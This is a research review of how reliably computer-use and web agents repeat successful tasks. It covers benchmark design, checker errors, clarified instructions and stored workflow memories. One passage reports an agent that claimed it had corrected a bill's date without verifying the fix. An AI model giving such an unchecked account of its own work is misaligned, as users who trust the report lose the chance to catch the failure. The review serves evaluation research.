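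It is unclear why deterministic decoding hurt Qwen but made OpenCUA and UI-TARS more reliable on the same benchmark. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that an agent without randomness is less able to adapt when the screen varies slightly. That could explain Qwen's result, but not why the other two improved. They attribute the difference to how each model generates its output, but did not test this further. They also did not try deterministic decoding on GPT-5, Claude or Kimi, so we don't know whether it would help a stronger agent.

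Their next experiment kept deterministic decoding and also fixed the plan. Before the repeated runs, the model wrote a numbered list of steps based on the first screenshot. Every run received this list, with an instruction to follow it closely but adapt to the screen where necessary. Qwen regained nearly all of the 20 tasks it had lost, but did no better than with random output and no fixed plan. OpenCUA gained only three more tasks than it had from deterministic decoding alone. The model writes such a plan before trying anything, so if it confused GitLab's reviewer field with the assignee field, every run would repeat the mistake.

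### Cosmetic changes to the desktop

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the environment's influence directly by altering the desktop in ways that should not affect the tasks. The standard desktop has its dock on the left and a 24-pixel cursor. One altered version moved the dock to the bottom, doubled the cursor's size, replaced the icons and set the clock to Tokyo. The other moved the dock to the right, shrank the cursor, changed the wallpaper and icons, and set the clock to London. They then compared one run on each of the three desktops with three runs on the standard desktop.

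Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most reliable agent, also had the clearest loss. Its number of reliably solved tasks fell by a net 20, and its implied retention fell from 87% to 83%. GPT-5 had a net loss of 10, which is within the range of chance. Kimi lost only one, but it had fewer to lose because it was already so inconsistent on the standard desktop.

The experiment changed several settings at once, so it can't show which one caused the loss. The time zone may matter more than the wallpaper because it can change the date an agent sees, although the paper classes all the changes as purely cosmetic. The loss still matters to anyone who plans to run an agent on more than one computer, since the same task could produce different results because of settings such as the dock's position.

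### What the instruction leaves out

Sometimes an agent's results vary because the task is ambiguous and the check accepts only one reasonable interpretation. For example, "Make Times New Roman the default font" could refer to the open document or to every future document. An agent that chooses between these interpretations at random will pass some runs and fail others, even if it carries out both perfectly.

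Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used GPT-5 to rewrite the instructions. They gave it the original instruction, the first screenshot, the task's settings and the checker's code, and told it to add only details that the checker tested and the instruction omitted, without turning the task into a list of steps. They then compared three runs with each version of the instructions, using both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reviewed tasks whose results had changed sharply. They corrected 25 rewritten instructions by hand, 20 because the new version had made the task impossible and five because it had made the task too easy. In one, GPT-5 had asked for a darker image when the user wanted a brighter one. In another, it had included the address of the web page that the agent was supposed to find.

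When the instructions were clarified to state exactly what the checker required, GPT-5 gained 48 reliably solved tasks and Claude gained 22. Their implied retention rose from 79% to 85% and from 87% to 92%, respectively, so they solved more tasks and repeated their successes more often. Kimi's average success also rose, from 50.8% to 55.5%, but its implied retention stayed at about 70%, so it was no more consistent on the tasks it could do.

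These gains show how much better the agents could do if someone supplied the missing details. A deployed agent has no checker to consult. The user may not realise that the instruction is ambiguous, and the agent may not realise that it has guessed. Some rewrites go well beyond what most users would say. One task originally asked for a table entry about the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The rewrite gave the address of his Google Scholar profile, listed all six columns and specified which publication to choose. Success rose from 0% to 100%, partly because the agent no longer had to search for the profile.

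In another case, the clarification made the instruction fit a faulty checker instead of the user's wishes. The user wanted the addresses of five self-service visa machines in Shenzhen, but a coding error made the checker accept only three. The rewritten instruction asked for three, and the agent went from succeeding in none of its three runs to succeeding in all three.

Some of the measured unreliability may therefore come from the benchmark rather than the agent. WebArena has similar problems. Ye and colleagues describe a task in which a user who grinds their teeth asks to see something that could help. The expected answer is a product from the shop, such as a mouth guard, but the agent recommended seeing a dentist. The benchmark counts this as a failure, though many people would consider it a sensible answer.

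### Another attempt, with or without an explanation

A user can also clarify a task after seeing what the agent got wrong. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues simulated this with a language model acting as the user. The model received the instruction, a record of the agent's attempt and the checker's results, and wrote two to four sentences about the problem. The agent could then try again, up to five times. In a comparison condition, the agent also had five retries but was told only that its previous attempt had failed.

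Specific feedback produced the largest gains in the study for all three models. GPT-5 gained 68 reliably solved tasks, Claude 34 and Kimi 100. With feedback, Kimi solved 63.4% of tasks in all three runs, up from 35.7% originally. But each of those runs allowed up to six attempts, so the result measures the reliability of an agent and an attentive user together.

Comparing clarified instructions with plain retries helps to separate misunderstandings from mistakes. Kimi gained 50 tasks from retrying after being told only that it had failed, but only nine from having the instructions clarified in advance. Many of its failures were apparently slips or bad choices that it could avoid on another attempt. GPT-5 and Claude did about as well in one attempt with clear instructions as in several with unclear ones, which suggests that misunderstandings mattered more for them.

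The simulated user knew far more than most real users. After the agent changed the font only in the open document, the user named the configuration file and the value it should contain. In another task, the user asked the agent to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". The agent did so, but the checker tested a different setting, the delay before the computer counts as idle. The user's feedback included the exact name of that setting, so the agent passed by doing something the user hadn't originally asked for.

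Even the plain retries require someone to notice the failure, and a deployed agent may not know that it has failed. Its own report can also be wrong. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that it had dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March and tried to correct it. It never checked whether the correction had worked, and it wrongly reported that the bill had the right date. A user who trusted that report would have had no reason to ask for another attempt.

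A retry may also come too late. If an agent needs three attempts to send a payment, the failed ones could be expensive, whereas in a private spreadsheet they would be a nuisance.

### Plans that change from run to run

Clear instructions still leave the agent to choose a method. It might edit a spreadsheet through the menus on one run and write a small program on the next, and one method may be more reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore tried to steer the agent towards methods that had already worked. They ran each task several times with the clarified instructions, then used a language model to compare the successes with the failures and produce a step-by-step plan and lists of things to do and avoid. They gave the agent this advice on its next runs and revised the advice once more based on the results.

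This advice drew on the agent's previous attempts at the task, unlike the fixed plan in the earlier experiment. If every run had failed, the model looked for the attempt that made the most progress. The method relied on the benchmark's checker to label runs as successes or failures. Outside a benchmark, a user or another program would have to label them, and a wrong label could keep a bad approach in use.

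Compared with clarified instructions alone, GPT-5 reliably solved 15 more tasks after the first round of advice and 27 more after the second, though only the second gain was significant by McNemar's test. Kimi reliably solved 19 more after the first round and 15 more after the second. After the first round, Kimi's average success rose only from 55.5% to 56.7%, but its implied retention rose from 69% to 77%. This is almost the reverse of what clarified instructions did for Kimi, and it is the study's best evidence that changing plans were a cause of Kimi's inconsistency.

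Claude lost 15 reliably solved tasks after the first round, and the loss shrank to 4 after the second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the advice was incomplete because Claude often works by writing code. The system that prepared the advice used descriptions of visible changes between screenshots, and code can change a file without changing the screen. The loss could also be due to chance. The table reports 24 significance tests, and about one should appear significant at the 5% level even if none of the changes had any effect.

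The design gives another reason to doubt that bad advice broke tasks Claude had been solving reliably. A task received no advice if all its earlier runs had succeeded. If those were the same three runs that determined the starting score, as the description implies, then the tasks Claude stopped solving reliably failed on a rerun without any advice in the first round, so advice could not have caused those failures. In an ordinary repeat test, about as many flaky tasks would have moved the other way and succeeded three times out of three. The advice may have prevented some of those gains.

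## Can WebArena and Mind2Web style benchmarks measure this?

To find out whether an agent repeats its successes, a tester must restore the same starting state before every run and use a checker that judges each run correctly. A wrong verdict changes the success count just as a mistake by the agent would. The tester should also vary some conditions without changing what the user wants, such as the other records on the site or the page where the agent starts. Otherwise, the test can't distinguish an agent that can do the task from one that repeats memorised clicks.

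D'Oro and colleagues rated ten benchmarks against five similar criteria, and none met them all. Their own new benchmark, DigiWorld, did, but they also wrote the criteria.

### Saved pages

Mind2Web's pages are files that never change, so restoring the state is easy, but the agent's actions have no effect on them. A tester could ask an agent for the same next action ten times and count how often its choice changes. This would measure how consistent single choices are, but not whether an agent that chooses differently in one run can still reach the goal. Similarly, a maintainer who rewrites a faulty step can check whether the new choice matches the human worker's, but can't run the rest of the workflow to see if the repair works.

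Mind2Web can measure transfer, or how well an agent performs on websites that are new to it. El Hattami and colleagues ran a single round for this purpose. On unseen websites, SKILL.nb got 38.1% of steps right and ReasoningBank, the next best method, got 34.9%. In unseen domains, such as a new type of business, the figures were 39.7% and 36.6%. But SKILL.nb solved only 4.1% of the 177 tasks on unseen websites, or about seven. Even if the benchmark used working sites, seven tasks would be too few for a useful retention rate. If the agent solved all seven again, the Wilson interval would still run from 65% to 100%.

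### Live websites

Later benchmarks in the Mind2Web family test agents on real websites. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) describes Online-Mind2Web as 300 tasks that take fewer than ten actions on average, with a language model as the judge. Mind2Web 2 itself has 130 longer research tasks, such as finding five pieces of furniture within a budget.

Prices and stock change, so a stored answer would soon be wrong. Mind2Web 2 stores requirements instead. A judging program splits the agent's answer into claims, such as the price of a wardrobe, and uses a language model to check each claim against the page the agent cited. The average task has a tree of 50 such checks and subtotals. People who reviewed the judging programs' decisions found 99% of them correct. Online-Mind2Web's judge can also accept an answer that would have been wrong a month earlier.

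Flexible judging deals with outdated answers but not with tasks that have become impossible. At least two people validated each Mind2Web 2 task before it entered the benchmark, which shows only that the task was possible then.

Nor can a tester put a live site back to how it was. Suppose an agent finds a suitable wardrobe one Monday and fails the next. It may have made a mistake, but the shop may also have sold out, moved its filters or started asking visitors to prove that they are human. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) lists similar cases in OSWorld, some of whose tasks use real websites. Speedtest.net removed the option of exporting results as a file, for instance, and the car-rental site Budget.com added a test to block automated visitors. (D'Oro and colleagues rate OSWorld as independent of the live internet, which these cases contradict.)

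A tester can at least look for such changes before blaming the agent. In *PERSONATRAIL*, Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026) test agents on requests that refer to a user's browsing history, such as finding last Tuesday's recipe again. Before each round of testing, they replay the recorded route for every request. If the replay fails, a language model looks for another route to the same goal, and if there is none, they drop the request. They adopted this strategy from Mind2Web-Live, another benchmark on real websites.

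Yang and colleagues use the replay only to keep their benchmark valid, but it could also help to explain failures. If the recorded clicks no longer work but the goal is still reachable, the interface has changed and the task has not. This is version drift, and an agent that fails such a task has failed to adapt. Failing a task that nobody can complete any more is not the agent's fault, so a tester using this method to measure retention would need to count only the tasks that stayed possible in every round, and to report how many dropped out.

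### Repairs to WebArena and OSWorld

WebArena avoids these problems because its sites run on the tester's own machine. *WebArena-Pro*, a newer benchmark with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, also runs each task in isolation, so one task's changes can't affect another. WebArena's main weakness for repeat testing has been its checkers.

El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) audited all 812 WebArena tasks for *WebArena Verified*, clarifying ambiguous instructions and repairing faulty checks. The original checkers often searched the agent's answer for specific text or used a language model to judge whether it was right. The revised benchmark asks for answers in a fixed format and compares them by type, so different ways of writing the same date or price count as equal. *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the documentation from ServiceNow, the company behind the revision, includes a task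 that asks for the number of successful orders in each month. The checker accepts both "Jan" and "January". For another task, about airports, ServiceNow added a note telling the agent to give each airport's name, state and zip code in separate fields.

The revision also catches some false successes. In the original WebArena, an agent asked to look up data could pass by opening the right page without reporting the data. The agent must now also state whether it was retrieving data, changing something or only navigating, and the checker compares this answer with what the task required. This rule could create a new kind of false failure, because an agent that finds the right data but gives the wrong answer about what it was doing will fail.

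For the one baseline agent tested, the revised checkers reduced the number of correct runs marked as failures by about 11%. The revision also includes a smaller set of difficult tasks, called Hard. A score on Hard means little without the version, because the set has 137 tasks in the paper and 258 in the documentation. El Hattami and colleagues used 258 tasks to test SKILL.nb's components.

Two other changes matter more for repeat testing. The checker works from a log of the traffic between the browser and the site, so a tester can keep the logs and rescore old runs. Each result also records the task version and a checksum, a code that changes if anyone edits the checker or the task data. Without these records, a tester who updated the checker between runs could mistake the update's effect for a change in the agent.

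The traffic log also makes the checker less dependent on the page's layout, which helps when GitLab moves to a new version. But an upgrade can also change the requests a page sends, so the tester should have a person complete some tasks on the new version and confirm that the checker accepts them. El Hattami led both WebArena-Verified and SKILL.nb, the system that later scored best on that benchmark, so it would be valuable for outsiders to rescore the saved logs.

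OSWorld needed a similar overhaul. XLANG Lab, which maintains it, spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before their release in April 2024. But by July 2025, AI companies and other users had sent the lab about 300 reports of problems, and a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them. The team mostly changed the checkers rather than the tasks, to keep old and new scores as comparable as possible. It also replaced some websites that blocked agents and marked the tasks most likely to change again.

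### How a checker error looks like unreliability

One OSWorld task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent can select the paragraphs one at a time or both together, and only the second changes the blank line between them. Either result should satisfy the user, but the original checker accepted only one, so an agent that switched between the two methods would appear unreliable.

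A faulty set-up can have the same effect. Another task asks the agent to insert a screenshot at the cursor's position in a document. A script pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line, but sometimes did so before LibreOffice had finished loading, so the agent started from the wrong state. This could depend on the machine's speed, so the same agent might succeed on one computer and fail on another. XLANG Lab changed the set-up to wait for the document to open.

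*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* indicates how common wrong verdicts are. WebArena-Lite consists of 165 tasks selected from WebArena. The audit used the original checkers, not the revised ones. The agent ran on GPT-5.5 with a memory component that records what each action achieved. In half of the tests, it also received written guidance on useful routes through the sites. Human reviewers examined every run that the checker had marked as failed.

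| Agent | Steps allowed | Successes according to the checker | Successes after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 15 | 49 | 58 |
| Memory only | 25 | 43 | 57 |
| Memory and guidance | 15 | 49 | 61 |
| Memory and guidance | 25 | 51 | 63 |

When the agent without guidance had more steps available, the checker counted six fewer completed tasks, but human review reduced the loss to one. Some of the rejected runs contained a correct answer in the wrong format. In others, the agent made the right change but the checker missed it, or finished with an action that the checker couldn't handle. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) also warn that rule-based checkers may not recognise every successful run.

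The checker rejected between 15.5% and 24.6% of the runs that people judged successful. The effect on retention depends on how these errors are distributed. If the checker rejected correct runs at random 15.5% of the time, an agent that never failed would have a measured retention of 0.845³, or about 60%, over three further runs. At 24.6%, it would be 43%. If the checker instead rejected the same tasks every time, those tasks would never join the initially solved group, and measured retention would be 100%. The real effect lies between these extremes, and measured retention will be lower for an agent that words its answers differently from run to run.

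False successes distort retention too. If the checker wrongly accepts the first run and correctly rejects the second, the agent seems to have lost a task it never completed. The reviewers looked only at runs the checker had rejected, so their corrected totals may still include false successes.

### A script that never looks at the screen

A benchmark that never changes can give a misleading result, even with perfect resets and a perfect checker. A blind replay script by D'Oro and colleagues matched or beat the model it copied on two fixed benchmarks.

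| Benchmark | Model copied | Model's success rate | Script's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of its 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

Suppose a model attempts each task *k* times, and a script saves one successful recording, if there is one, and replays it. On a deterministic benchmark with a fixed starting state, the replay will always succeed. The script therefore solves every task that the model solved at least once in *k* attempts, so its expected success rate is the model's pass@k. With enough attempts, the script could solve every task that the model has any chance of solving.

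In theory, the script's retention would be 100% because it would repeat each recording perfectly, although D'Oro and colleagues note small mismatches between runs in practice. Perfect retention on a fixed benchmark may mean only that an agent has stored the right clicks. A recording could create the merge request from "redesign" to "main" whenever GitLab was reset to its original state, but it would fail if the list of reviewers grew or the user named another branch.

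El Hattami and colleagues make this kind of memorisation harder by varying the start page and the wording. But the details of each request and the data on the site stay the same, so the correct answers do too. Their test alone can't rule out that an agent has stored the answer instead of a way to find it.

### Varying the conditions

D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld to prevent this. It consists of 15 Android apps for activities such as banking, shopping and email, with 387 task templates. A template might ask the agent to send a given amount of money to a given person. For each run, the tester can vary the details of the request, the data in the app, the visual theme and the starting screen. For example, the account might hold three contacts or fifty, and the app might be in light or dark mode. Together, these options give more than 3.2 million configurations.

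Random combinations could easily produce impossible tasks, so software checks them in advance. For instance, it confirms that the account holds enough money for the transfer, and it excludes tasks whose goal the starting data already meets. After the run, the checker compares the app's database with its initial state.

The replay script now succeeds only on simple tasks such as opening the contacts list, where the button is always in the same place. Real agents are also sensitive to the variations. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate rose or fell by an average of 16 percentage points when only the theme changed, 17 with different data and 14 with a different starting screen. Some of this movement is chance, because the averages ignore the direction of each change and so random differences don't cancel out. Two sets of 20 runs on a task with a true success rate of 50% would differ by about 12.5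 points on average even if nothing had changed.

D'Oro and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 twenty times on each configuration they sampled. GPT-5.4 was clearly behind, but the confidence intervals for Claude and Gemini overlapped too widely to show which was better. With the simple textbook interval, the researchers would have picked a winner between Claude and Gemini on three of the 15 apps, but the more careful method showed too much uncertainty to choose.

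D'Oro and colleagues calculate confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the existing results, allowing repeats, and uses the spread of the resulting scores as the confidence interval. Theirs redraws the task templates, the configurations and the individual runs. They tested the method on simulated data with a known true score. When they redrew only the runs, the 95% interval contained the true score just 17% of the time. Redrawing configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding templates raised it to 95%. A tester who runs one configuration twenty times therefore learns a lot about that configuration but little about others.

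DigiWorld's published results give average success rates rather than retention, but its design would suit a retention test. A tester could find the tasks an agent completes in one configuration and repeat them with different data, themes and starting screens. The request would stay fixed, since changing the recipient or amount changes what the user wants. This test wouldn't cover software upgrades because the apps would stay the same. Testing an upgrade would require a benchmark built from several versions of an interface.

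Testers can also add variation to existing benchmarks. *WAREX*, by Kara and colleagues, simulates common website failures by interfering with the network connection. Success rates fell significantly on WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL, another set of simulated websites. This tests how an agent handles temporary faults, but it doesn't prevent memorisation, because the data and layout stay the same.

### Separating the agent from its test environment

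If a task succeeds one month and fails the next, a tester needs to know whether the agent or the test environment caused the difference. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) developed a useful method for coding agents. They reran the tests behind 1,929 recorded results from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, using the same finished program changes. The agent did not run again, so any change in verdict had to come from the test environment or the tests.

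They ran the tests on each change six times in fresh containers, three times with four processors and three times with only a quarter of one. This allowed them to separate three effects:

- **Rerun instability.** The three runs with four processors disagree with each other.
- **Limited computing resources.** The majority verdict changes when less processing power is available.
- **Drift of the test environment.** The majority verdict with four processors differs from the original recorded verdict.

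Only two results were unstable, and only those two changed with less processing power. Drift affected 23 results, or about 1.2%. Seven of these changed because someone had revised the list of required tests. Nine depended on a web address that the isolated containers couldn't reach. The last seven had no clear cause and did not recur when Ding and colleagues repeated the test on a second machine. In a separate check, rebuilding the containers changed 16 majority verdicts.

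These small errors did not change which version of the agent ranked first, but that version had a comfortable lead, solving 100 of 200 tasks against the runner-up's 87. The same errors could matter in a closer comparison. They may also be more common with computer-use agents, whose results can depend on how quickly a page loads.

A tester could adapt the method to WebArena-Verified in stages. Rescoring the saved traffic logs would reveal any change in the checker. Replaying a successful run's recorded clicks on a restored site, at both normal and reduced processing power, would then test the site and its timing without the model. A replay is more sensitive to timing than a real agent is, because a script may click before a slow page has loaded, while an agent can wait. Even so, if the recording that once created Jossy's merge request now fails on what should be the same GitLab, the tester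 should check the site before concluding that the agent has become less reliable.

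## Do saved workflows and memories keep working when they are run again?

Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank store written advice, SKILL.nb combines text with code, and PreAct stores programs that run without a model. Whether a stored success can be repeated depends partly on how the agent uses it and on whether anyone checked it before storing it.

### Written advice in the prompt

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, turn successful runs into written workflows. Each workflow has a short description of its goal and a series of steps. A step describes the state of the page, gives the reasoning for the next action, and then gives the action itself. The agent collects workflows as it works through a series of tasks:

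1. The agent attempts a task. At first, its memory contains only a description of basic actions such as clicking and typing.
2. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If the verdict is success, a language model extracts routines that are likely to recur and replaces specific values with placeholders. A run that bought dry cat food, for example, can produce a workflow for searching for any product.
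4. The agent adds the new workflows to its prompt for later tasks on the same website.

Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On WebArena's map site, the agent first learned to find a place by its name and then used those steps in a workflow for finding a place's zip code.

A successful merge request could produce a workflow that tells the agent to choose the two branches, continue to the form and select the named person as reviewer. On the next run, the model reads this advice but still chooses every click itself. If the judge accepts a run that made Jossy the assignee instead of the reviewer, the advice for every later merge request may include the wrong dropdown.

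*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores general lessons instead of step-by-step routines. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. A lesson from the merge request might be to read a field's label before filling it in when two fields look alike. The agent also learns from failures, which Agent Workflow Memory discards. After each task, a language model judges whether the run succeeded, and the agent extracts strategies from a success or warnings from a failure. Before the next task, it searches the bank for the past experiences most similar to the new request and adds their lessons to the model's instructions. The basic system only adds lessons and has no step for removing one that turns out to be wrong.

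Both systems raised success rates in their developers' own tests. With GPT-4, Agent Workflow Memory solved 35.5% of WebArena tasks, compared with 15.0% for the underlying agent with the same view of the page. The method gave little or no benefit when Ouyang and colleagues tested it on newer models, leaving out the map site. Written workflows raised success from 46.7% to 47.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and lowered it from 41.7% to 40.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ReasoningBank reached 53.9% and 46.3% with the same two models. These tests scored each task once, so they show whether memory helps with the next task but not whether the agent can repeat a task it has already solved.

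### A notebook with checks at every step

El Hattami and colleagues store each SKILL.nb workflow as a Jupyter notebook, a common document format that holds text, runnable code and the output the code produced. The notebook begins with the workflow's purpose and the inputs it needs, followed by the steps. A step can have four main parts:

- **Intent.** This is the goal of the step, in a sentence.
- **Procedure.** These are written instructions for reaching the goal.
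- **Code.** This is browser code that carries out the step. It is optional.
- **Gates.** A gate is an executable check on the visible state of the program before or after a step. It can test things like the page's address, its text or the value in a form field, but it has no access to the benchmark's checker.

In the merge-request workflow, one step's intent is to open GitLab's page for comparing branches. Its procedure is to work out the site's address, go to the project's page for new merge requests and wait for the branch controls to load. The gate before the step checks that the project's path is complete and that the user is logged in. The gate after it checks the page's address, its heading and the presence of both branch fields. In one recorded run, the second gate failed because the server's address was misspelt. The notebook kept the error message directly below the code that caused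 it, where a maintainer or repair agent could easily find it.

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes another system, PolySkill, which also separates a skill's abstract goal from its concrete implementation so that the agent can reuse the skill more widely.

SKILL.nb treats a new workflow as provisional and releases it for reuse after enough similar runs and a successful validation. Each step also needs enough successful examples before it gets code, and it can lose that code if it needs repair too often. El Hattami and colleagues set these thresholds using earlier logs, which they kept separate from the evaluation tasks. SKILL.nb therefore began its first round with no stored workflows but with rules already tuned on those logs.

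### From code to procedure to intent

When the agent reaches a step, it tries the most specific instructions first. For the step that assigns Roshan Jossy as reviewer, the sequence could go like this:

1. **Check the starting page.** The first gate tests whether the merge-request form is open and has a reviewer field. If the page has changed, the agent tries to fix the mismatch, for example by closing a notice that covers the form. If it can't, the step fails.
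2. **Run the code.** The code finds the reviewer dropdown, types Jossy's name and selects him. The second gate then checks that the reviewer field shows his name.
3. **Follow the procedure.** If the code fails because the dropdown has moved, the model reads the written instructions and looks for the dropdown itself. The same gate checks the result.
4. **Work from the intent.** If the procedure no longer fits the page either, the model receives only the goal of assigning the requested reviewer and has to find its own way.

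Once the step succeeds, the agent tries the next step's code. A changed dropdown therefore adds some work to one step, while the rest of the workflow can still run as code.

If all three attempts fail, the agent makes a new plan for the remaining steps only if at least 25% of the workflow's steps have failed or needed repair during the run. Otherwise, the run ends in failure. El Hattami and colleagues use a percentage so that the rule applies equally to short and long workflows, but a single failed step triggers a new plan in a four-step workflow and ends the run in a five-step one, where it is only 20% of the steps.

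The fallback also depends on an accurate gate. If the gate only checks that Jossy's name appears somewhere on the form, it will pass when he is the assignee, and the agent will submit the wrong request without trying the fallback. A gate that wrongly reports failure can be just as harmful. After a payment, for example, the agent could fall back to the written procedure and pay again.

El Hattami and colleagues removed the system's parts one at a time and ran each version on WebArena-Verified's 258 Hard tasks. The full system solved 38.4%. Without code it solved 33.3%, without gates 32.6%, and with code but no fallback 31.0%. The reduced versions solved 13 to 19 fewer tasks than the full system, but each version was run only once and the confidence intervals overlap. The results suggest that the parts help but don't reliably show how much each contributes. The full system fell back to a written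 procedure or a bare intent on 18% of tasks, even though the website's version hadn't changed.

### The frozen retention test

To measure retention, El Hattami and colleagues took the tasks each system had solved in its first round and froze the stored artefacts behind those successes. These were the released workflow for SKILL.nb, the collection of workflows for Agent Workflow Memory, and the stored lessons for ReasoningBank. Each system then attempted its tasks three more times without changing what it had stored.

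The testers reset the website before every run but varied the start page and the wording of the instructions. They chose each new start page by following random links on the same site, except when a task required a particular page. They used a language model to reword the instructions without changing the names, values or goal. A second model compared each rewording with the original, and the testers kept only those close in meaning, preferring ones that used different words. The testers gave all three systems the same variations and ran them on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex.

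The last column of the table multiplies the first two rates to estimate how many of the 812 tasks each system solved in all four runs.

| System | Solved in the first round | Retention over three further runs | Share of all tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb | 53.7% | 91.7% | about 49% |
| ReasoningBank | 49.8% | 76.2% | about 38% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 46.4% | 71.6% | about 33% |

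SKILL.nb led ReasoningBank by less than 4 percentage points in the first round but by about 11 points after four runs, with roughly 400 tasks compared with 308. Someone who chose SKILL.nb could therefore hand over about 90 more tasks with some confidence. If every task, retained or lost, had the same chance of success, these retention rates would correspond to success rates of about 97%, 91% and 89% per run.

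The gap between SKILL.nb and the other two, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, is too large to be chance. If the denominators are all the first-round successes, the 95% Wilson intervals are about 89% to 94% for SKILL.nb, 72% to 80% for ReasoningBank and 67% to 76% for Agent Workflow Memory. The last two intervals overlap, so the order of ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory is less certain.

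The systems couldn't add anything to their stores during this test, so the losses must come from what they had already stored, how they used it, or how the model handled the new start pages and wording, rather than from bad lessons added later. El Hattami and colleagues ran a separate five-round experiment with updates switched on, and also tested repairs to the artefacts that failed here.

### How far to trust the comparison

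The retention rates cover different sets of tasks, and multiplying by first-round success corrects for this only if every first-round success entered the retention test. It is unclear whether this holds for SKILL.nb, because the test used its released workflows, and the system releases a workflow only after enough similar runs. El Hattami and colleagues don't say how they treated tasks that the agent solved before a workflow was released. If they left these out, the 91.7% would mainly describe common kinds of task, and the 49% would be too high. Comparing the three systems only on tasks that all of them solved in the first round would avoid this problem.

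With CodeAct left out, the study also has no retention figure for an agent without memory. The three memoryless agents tested on OSWorld had implied retention rates of 70% to 87% over two further runs, though they used other models on another benchmark, so the comparison is rough. ReasoningBank's 76.2% and Agent Workflow Memory's 71.6% fall within that range, so they don't show that memory made either system more consistent. SKILL.nb's 91.7% is above the range despite an extra run and the changes in wording, which makes it more likely that its stored workflows helped.

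The systems also ran with different model settings. SKILL.nb carried out tasks at a temperature of 0.2 and ReasoningBank at 0.7, which made ReasoningBank's output more random and could account for some of its losses. Temperature can't explain the whole ranking, though, because Agent Workflow Memory ran at zero and had the lowest retention. The two older systems also had a higher setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and this may have helped them.

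El Hattami and colleagues state that they reran every method with GPT-5.3 Codex on WebArena-Verified. But their first-round scores for Agent Workflow Memory on the shop, administration, forum and GitLab tasks (48.1%, 49.3%, 68.9% and 40.0%) are identical to those Ouyang and colleagues had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original WebArena. Three of their CodeAct scores also match Ouyang and colleagues' scores for a memoryless agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Seven matches are hard to explain by chance when both the models and the checkers were different. If someone copied old figures into the table by mistake, Agent Workflow Memory's first-round rate would be unreliable, and so would the 33% calculated from it. ReasoningBank's scores don't match its published ones, so the comparison between SKILL.nb and ReasoningBank is less affected.

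SKILL.nb's developers ran all these tests themselves. They have released their code and data, so another group could check the baseline scores and repeat the retention test with CodeAct included. Running that test on SKILL.nb without its code, gates or fallback would also be useful. The experiment that removed these parts didn't measure retention, so it doesn't show which of them made the successes repeatable.

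### Programs that finish without doing the task

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) uses the model as little as possible in repeated runs. After an agent completes a task, a language model compiles the run into a program made of states and transitions. Each state includes a check on the screen, and each transition is an action that leads to another state. When a similar request arrives, PreAct selects a program, fills in the new details and runs it, checking the screen before each action. If a check fails, the full agent takes over from that point and finishes the task, and its run can then become a new program. SKILL.nb, by contrast, can return to code at the next step.

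One program adds a contact to an Android phone. The agent originally added a contact called Emilia Gonzalez, and the program takes the first name, last name and phone number as inputs so it can add other people. It has seven states, from the open contacts app to the saved contact.

This program could pass all its checks and run to the end without saving a contact. Li attributes the failure to a field that hadn't updated, so the name was never entered. After typing the first name, the program checks only that the last-name field is visible, which is true whether or not the first name was entered. After pressing "Save", it doesn't check that the new contact exists.

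Li found four other programs that could also complete every action and still score zero. One was meant to create a folder in a note-taking app, one to clear Chrome's history, one to add a formula to a spreadsheet, and one to add a chart to a spreadsheet. The formula program failed this way in all five repetitions and the chart program in four. The Chrome program did so in only two, because the browser's state varied slightly after each reset. So a stored program can give different results across runs even when no model is choosing its actions.

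### Checking before storing

PreAct tries to catch these programs before it stores them. It resets the task, runs the new program from the beginning, and stores it only if the program reaches its final state and the result passes the benchmark's completion check. Without the first condition, a program whose actions did nothing might pass the check if the device still held the result of an earlier run.

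Li tested this check on small sets of tasks from three benchmarks. The agent attempted each set first with an empty store and then with the programs it had saved. It used Gemini 3 Flash on AndroidWorld and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the other two benchmarks. The table gives the number of tasks solved, averaged over five repetitions, or four for WebArena.

| Benchmark | Tasks | With the check: first run → second run | Without the check: first run → second run |
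|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 11.0 → 9.6 |
| OSWorld | 6 | 5.0 → 5.2 | 5.2 → 2.8 |
| WebArena | 12 | 6.0 → 2.0 | 5.75 → 0 |

On AndroidWorld and OSWorld, the agent did slightly better on the second run if it checked its programs and worse if it didn't. Li subtracts one change from the other and credits the check with a gain of 2.6 tasks on each benchmark. This is probably too high for AndroidWorld, because the version without the check happened to solve 1.2 more tasks on its first run, when the store was empty and the check could have had little effect. Comparing only the second runs gives a gain of 1.4 tasks on AndroidWorld and 2.4 on OSWorld. The OSWorld result is more striking because without the check the agent lost almost half the tasks it had been able to do.

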